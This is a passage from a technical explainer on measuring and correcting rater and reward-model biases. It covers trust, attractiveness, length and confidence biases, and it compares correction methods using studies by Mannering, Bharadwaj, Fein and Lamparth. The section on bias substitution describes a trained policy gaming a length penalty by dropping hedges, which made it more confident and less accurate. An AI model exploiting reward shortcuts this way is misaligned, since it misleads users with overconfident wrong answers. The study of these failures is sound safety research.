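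The correction does not make the estimate more certain. With 200 raters, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.33. After correction, the interval widens to about 0.12 to 0.60, even if the auditor knows the reliabilities exactly.

Good reliability also requires many comparisons. In the earlier invented example, raters' trust coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.25. If the pairs' trust differences have a standard deviation of one point, each rater needs about 64 comparisons in each medium for a reliability of 0.5, and about 96 for 0.6. At ten minutes per comparison, 64 pairs of agent runs would take each rater more than ten hours, so the auditor would need short tasks or several sessions.

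Careless raters could make a bias seem to carry over. Someone who clicks at random has a trust coefficient near zero in every medium, while attentive raters have larger ones, and this alone would produce a positive correlation between media. To check for this, the auditor can add pairs with an obvious difference in quality, estimate how strongly each rater responds to quality, and see whether the correlation remains after controlling for that responsiveness.

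| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The average trust coefficient is clearly positive in all three media | The direction of the bias carries over |
| It is clearly positive for images but negative, or very close to zero, for behaviour | The direction does not carry over from images to behaviour |
| Raters' coefficients correlate clearly after both corrections | Raters who rely on trust in one medium tend to do so in another |
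| Raters differ within each medium, but the correlation is close to zero with a narrow interval | Testing raters on images will not identify those who are biased about behaviour |
| The intervals include both zero and large effects | The test needs more raters or more comparisons |

To test whether the size carries over, the auditor should decide in advance how close the two win rates must be, such as within two percentage points for the same difference in trust. If the more trustworthy-seeming image wins 55% of equal-quality pairs and the more trustworthy-seeming agent wins 62%, with a confidence interval of 59–65% for the agent, the direction has carried over but the size has not. A developer who used the image result to predict the bias in behaviour ratings would have underestimated it by more than half.

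## Reducing the bias and checking that the correction worked

A developer who finds a bias can change the raters' instructions, the rating form, the labels used to train the reward model, or the scores the model produces.

| Where to act | Example | Evidence that it reduces bias | Needs new ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ask for fidelity instead of personal preference | Tested: a smaller attractiveness bias, but not zero | Yes |
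| Rating form | Rate each quality separately, or check facts first | Plausible | Yes |
| Labels | Add pairs in which the favoured feature loses | Tested on language reward models, with mixed results | No, but needs retraining |
| Scores | Subtract the part that follows the impression | Tested on image and language reward models | No |

### Changing the instruction and the form

Naming the quality that raters should judge is the easiest change. In the user study by Mannering and colleagues, this reduced but did not eliminate the preference for attractive faces, so a developer may also need to change the form.

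ImageReward, the preference model whose scores were least related to attractiveness, used a more demanding rating procedure. Its raters wrote text descriptions and gave numerical quality ratings before ranking the images. Mannering and colleagues suggest that these steps may have focused raters on quality and slowed them down. But ImageReward also differs from the other models in its instructions, images and training, so its lower bias is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

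Separate questions let raters record an impression without counting it as quality. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 raters compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. For each of 400 pairs, they said which answer seemed more human and, separately, which they preferred. The form hid vote counts, dates and authors' names. The researchers counted how often the majority's choice differed between the two questions, which a single overall choice could not reveal.

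Asking separate questions does not guarantee that raters judge each quality independently. Raters for *SpeechCritic* (2026) compared speech recordings on five qualities and overall. A model that used only the five answers predicted the majority's overall choice about 92% of the time. The researchers warn that this does not show the five qualities determined the overall choice, and a halo effect could have raised all six answers. It is safer to have different people judge different qualities, or at least to ask about the target quality first.

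Long forms also tire people. *The urban right to AI* (2026) found that showing six criteria at once increased fatigue, so it showed raters three random criteria with each pair of images. Other projects slow raters down or train them. The form in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) requires at least ten seconds per pair. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required raters to match the researchers' own labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. A rater whose true agreement is only 70% would still pass that test about 24% of the time. If the practice labels favoured confident answers, the test would also select raters who favour them.

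Having raters check facts first is plausible for text, but merely allowing them to check is not enough. Hosking and colleagues' raters could look facts up and still reported few errors in assertive answers. A stricter method would give one group a plain list of each answer's claims to verify, without the answer itself, so that its tone could not influence them. A second group would then see the results and choose between the answers.

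A developer can test any of these forms by randomly assigning raters to the old or new version and giving both groups the same pairs of equally good outputs. If the new form cuts the win rate of the output that seems more trustworthy from 57% to 52%, detecting the change takes about 1,550 independent judgements per form.

### Adding counterexamples to the labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by adding training pairs in which an answer with the unwanted feature loses. They started with Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the losing answer to add it, for example by inserting jargon, and the researchers kept the original winner as the preferred answer. They mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena so that the new data would not differ too much from normal answers, then finetuned the reward models on the combined data.

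On average, the models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, barely changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
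| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The method made the models worse on the two features they had not overvalued. The models already chose lists about as often as people did, and agreeable answers slightly less often. In the new pairs, the answer with the added feature always lost, which teaches a model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. A developer should therefore use these pairs only for features the reward model favours too much. To teach the model to ignore a feature, the developer could add it to the winning answer in half of the new pairs.

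These figures measure agreement with the human majority, so they cannot show whether the method removes a bias that raters share. To test that, the developer would need to determine the better answer in each new pair by verified quality.

### Adjusting the score for attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues left their image reward models unchanged and corrected the scores afterwards. Their aim was for scores to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. The adjusted score is:

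Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

S is the original score and A is the face's attractiveness, which software predicts on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reward model favours attractive faces, β₀ is negative. The researchers choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise:

loss = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ × I(A; Ŝ)

The squared difference keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The mutual information, I(A; Ŝ), measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness reduces uncertainty about its adjusted score, and it is zero if the two are independent. The researchers estimate it by smoothing the data points into a continuous distribution. They set λ to eight times the variance of S so that the balance between the two terms does not depend on the scale of the scores.

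Adding a constant to every score does not change the mutual information, so the best β₁ is −β₀ times the average attractiveness, which keeps the average score the same. If β₀ is −0.5 and the average attractiveness is 0.6, then β₁ is 0.3. A face with an attractiveness of 0.9 loses 0.15 points, and a face at 0.2 gains 0.20.

The researchers produced 10,000 images with each of five generators, using prompts that did not mention attractiveness. For each generator, they fitted the correction on 1,000 images and tested it on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of four reward models and five generators, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.05, and the highest after correction was 0.11.

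The fall in correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 means the correction removed about three-quarters of the linear relationship. Some correlation remains partly because the loss also penalises changes to the scores. The adjusted scores would still correlate with the originals at about 0.97.

This correction would not remove the bias from a leaderboard of generators, because the researchers fitted it separately for each generator, which leaves each one's average score unchanged. A generator that makes more attractive faces overall would keep any advantage this gives it. An operator comparing generators would need to fit one β₀ and one β₁ to images from all of them.

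The correction depends on how accurately the predictor measures attractiveness, so the adjusted scores could still follow attractiveness as people see it. Mannering and colleagues do not report whether the adjusted scores still predict people's judgements of fidelity, or what happens when a generator is optimised against them.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected language reward models by changing the list of numbers, h, that a model computes from an answer just before it calculates the score. To find the direction that represents length, they averaged h over long correct answers, subtracted the average over short correct ones, and scaled the result to length one. They then removed that direction, p, from every new answer:

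corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h measures the component of h in the direction p. At α = 1 the correction removes all of that component, and at α = 0.5 it removes half. The reward model then calculates its score from the corrected h, without retraining.

The researchers tested the length correction on their school mathematics questions. The table shows how often each model chose a correct answer over an incorrect one, before and after the correction.

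| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

The four newer models became better at recognising padded correct answers and stayed about as accurate on short ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell to about chance, because it had earlier succeeded by preferring longer answers.

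A similar correction for uncertainty reduced the average accuracy loss on hedged correct answers from 22.6 percentage points to about zero. The correction for answer position helped some models much more than others.

On RewardBench2, a newer version of the general test, the five models' average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% before correction to 69.3% with all the corrections combined. The study's statistical test treated a loss of up to five points as acceptable, which is generous, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost about two points (79.8% to 77.9%). When the models were used to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% with the length correction.

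*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a related method that adjusts individual neurons instead of a whole direction. The method selects the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with an unwanted feature. If that feature also correlates with quality, either method can remove useful information.

### Removing too much

Suppose a reward model's score rises by 0.30 for each unit of perceived trust. Of this, 0.10 reflects real quality, because outputs that seem more trustworthy are also somewhat better on average, and the other 0.20 is bias. The table compares two outputs, A and B, where A seems one unit more trustworthy. For each correction, it shows A's lead in score and the model's predicted probability that A is preferred.

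| Amount subtracted per unit of trust | A and B equally good | A better by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 (55%) | +0.30 (57%) |
| 0.20 | 0 (50%) | +0.10 (52%) |
| 0.30 | −0.10 (48%) | 0 (50%) |

Subtracting 0.20 gives the right result in both cases. Subtracting all 0.30 removes the trust correlation, which looks like success, but the model now penalises A for seeming trustworthy. If A is better than B by less than 0.10, the model scores it below B. Optimising against these scores enlarges the error. At a KL penalty of 0.1, a deficit of 0.10 cuts the policy's odds of producing A rather than B to about 37% of what they were.

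The correction by Mannering and colleagues pushes scores towards complete independence from attractiveness. If the more attractive images also have fewer flaws, it removes some of the credit they deserve for that. A developer should instead estimate the size of the bias from pairs of images matched on quality and subtract only that amount.

Fein and colleagues over-corrected when they tried to improve how reward models treat stated confidence. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the level a model preferred and whether it could identify the correct answer, with a higher correlation being better.

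| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full removal worked best for the Qwen model but made both Llama models worse than no correction, so the developer has to choose the correction's strength separately for each model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) uses a sensible rule for language models that a developer could adapt to reward models. The rule is to use the strength that removes the most bias while preserving at least 90% of the behaviour on unbiased prompts.

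### When another bias takes its place

Even a correction of the right size can push the policy towards a different shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the answer. It tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four training runs at each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
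|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test with only those questions would not have shown the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty was the cause.

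One likely reason is that hedging adds words. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens, for which the strongest penalty subtracts 0.72 points. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping the hedge raises the score in two ways.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing on held-out pairs alone cannot show that a correction worked. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test pairs, but different base policies. One policy improves without gaining a new bias, one improves but gains another bias, one replaces the old bias with a new one, and one gets worse through over-correction. The test results are identical in all four cases, but the outcomes differ because a trained policy can produce combinations of features that are rare in the test pairs. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed came with enough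 evidence to rule out the harmful outcomes.

The choice of statistic can also hide a failed correction. When the researchers re-tested an earlier length correction on five reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now scored shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. Training rewards a policy for choosing between answers to the same prompt, so the developer should measure the bias within prompts.

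### Testing the corrected model

The re-test needs pairs that were not used to find the bias, fit the correction or choose its strength. Some of them should come from generators or vendors absent from the training data.

| What to check | Held-out pairs | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The original bias | Equal quality, different perceived trust | The more trustworthy-seeming output wins about half the time |
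| Target quality | One output verifiably better | Accuracy is no lower, and is similar whether the better or worse output seems more trustworthy |
| Other impressions | Equal quality, different confidence, length or attractiveness | Win rates are no further from half than before |

When checking for the original bias, the developer should decide in advance how close the win rate must be to 50%. Estimating a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 independent pairs.

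Overall accuracy can hide an over-correction. Suppose a reward model starts with 97% accuracy when the better output seems more trustworthy and 85% when the worse one does, for an average of 91%. A correction of exactly the right size would give about 93% in both groups. A correction twice that size would reverse the original figures to 85% and 97%, and the average would still be 91%.

The developer then has to use the corrected reward model, either to pick the best of many outputs or to train a policy briefly. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two base policies from different model families and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. For face images, the developer should also track attractiveness, age, gender and skin tone. The developer should compare the results with those from the same policies optimised against the uncorrected model,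 with similar average changes in KL divergence. Otherwise, a correction that shrinks the scores could seem to reduce the bias just because it weakens the optimisation.
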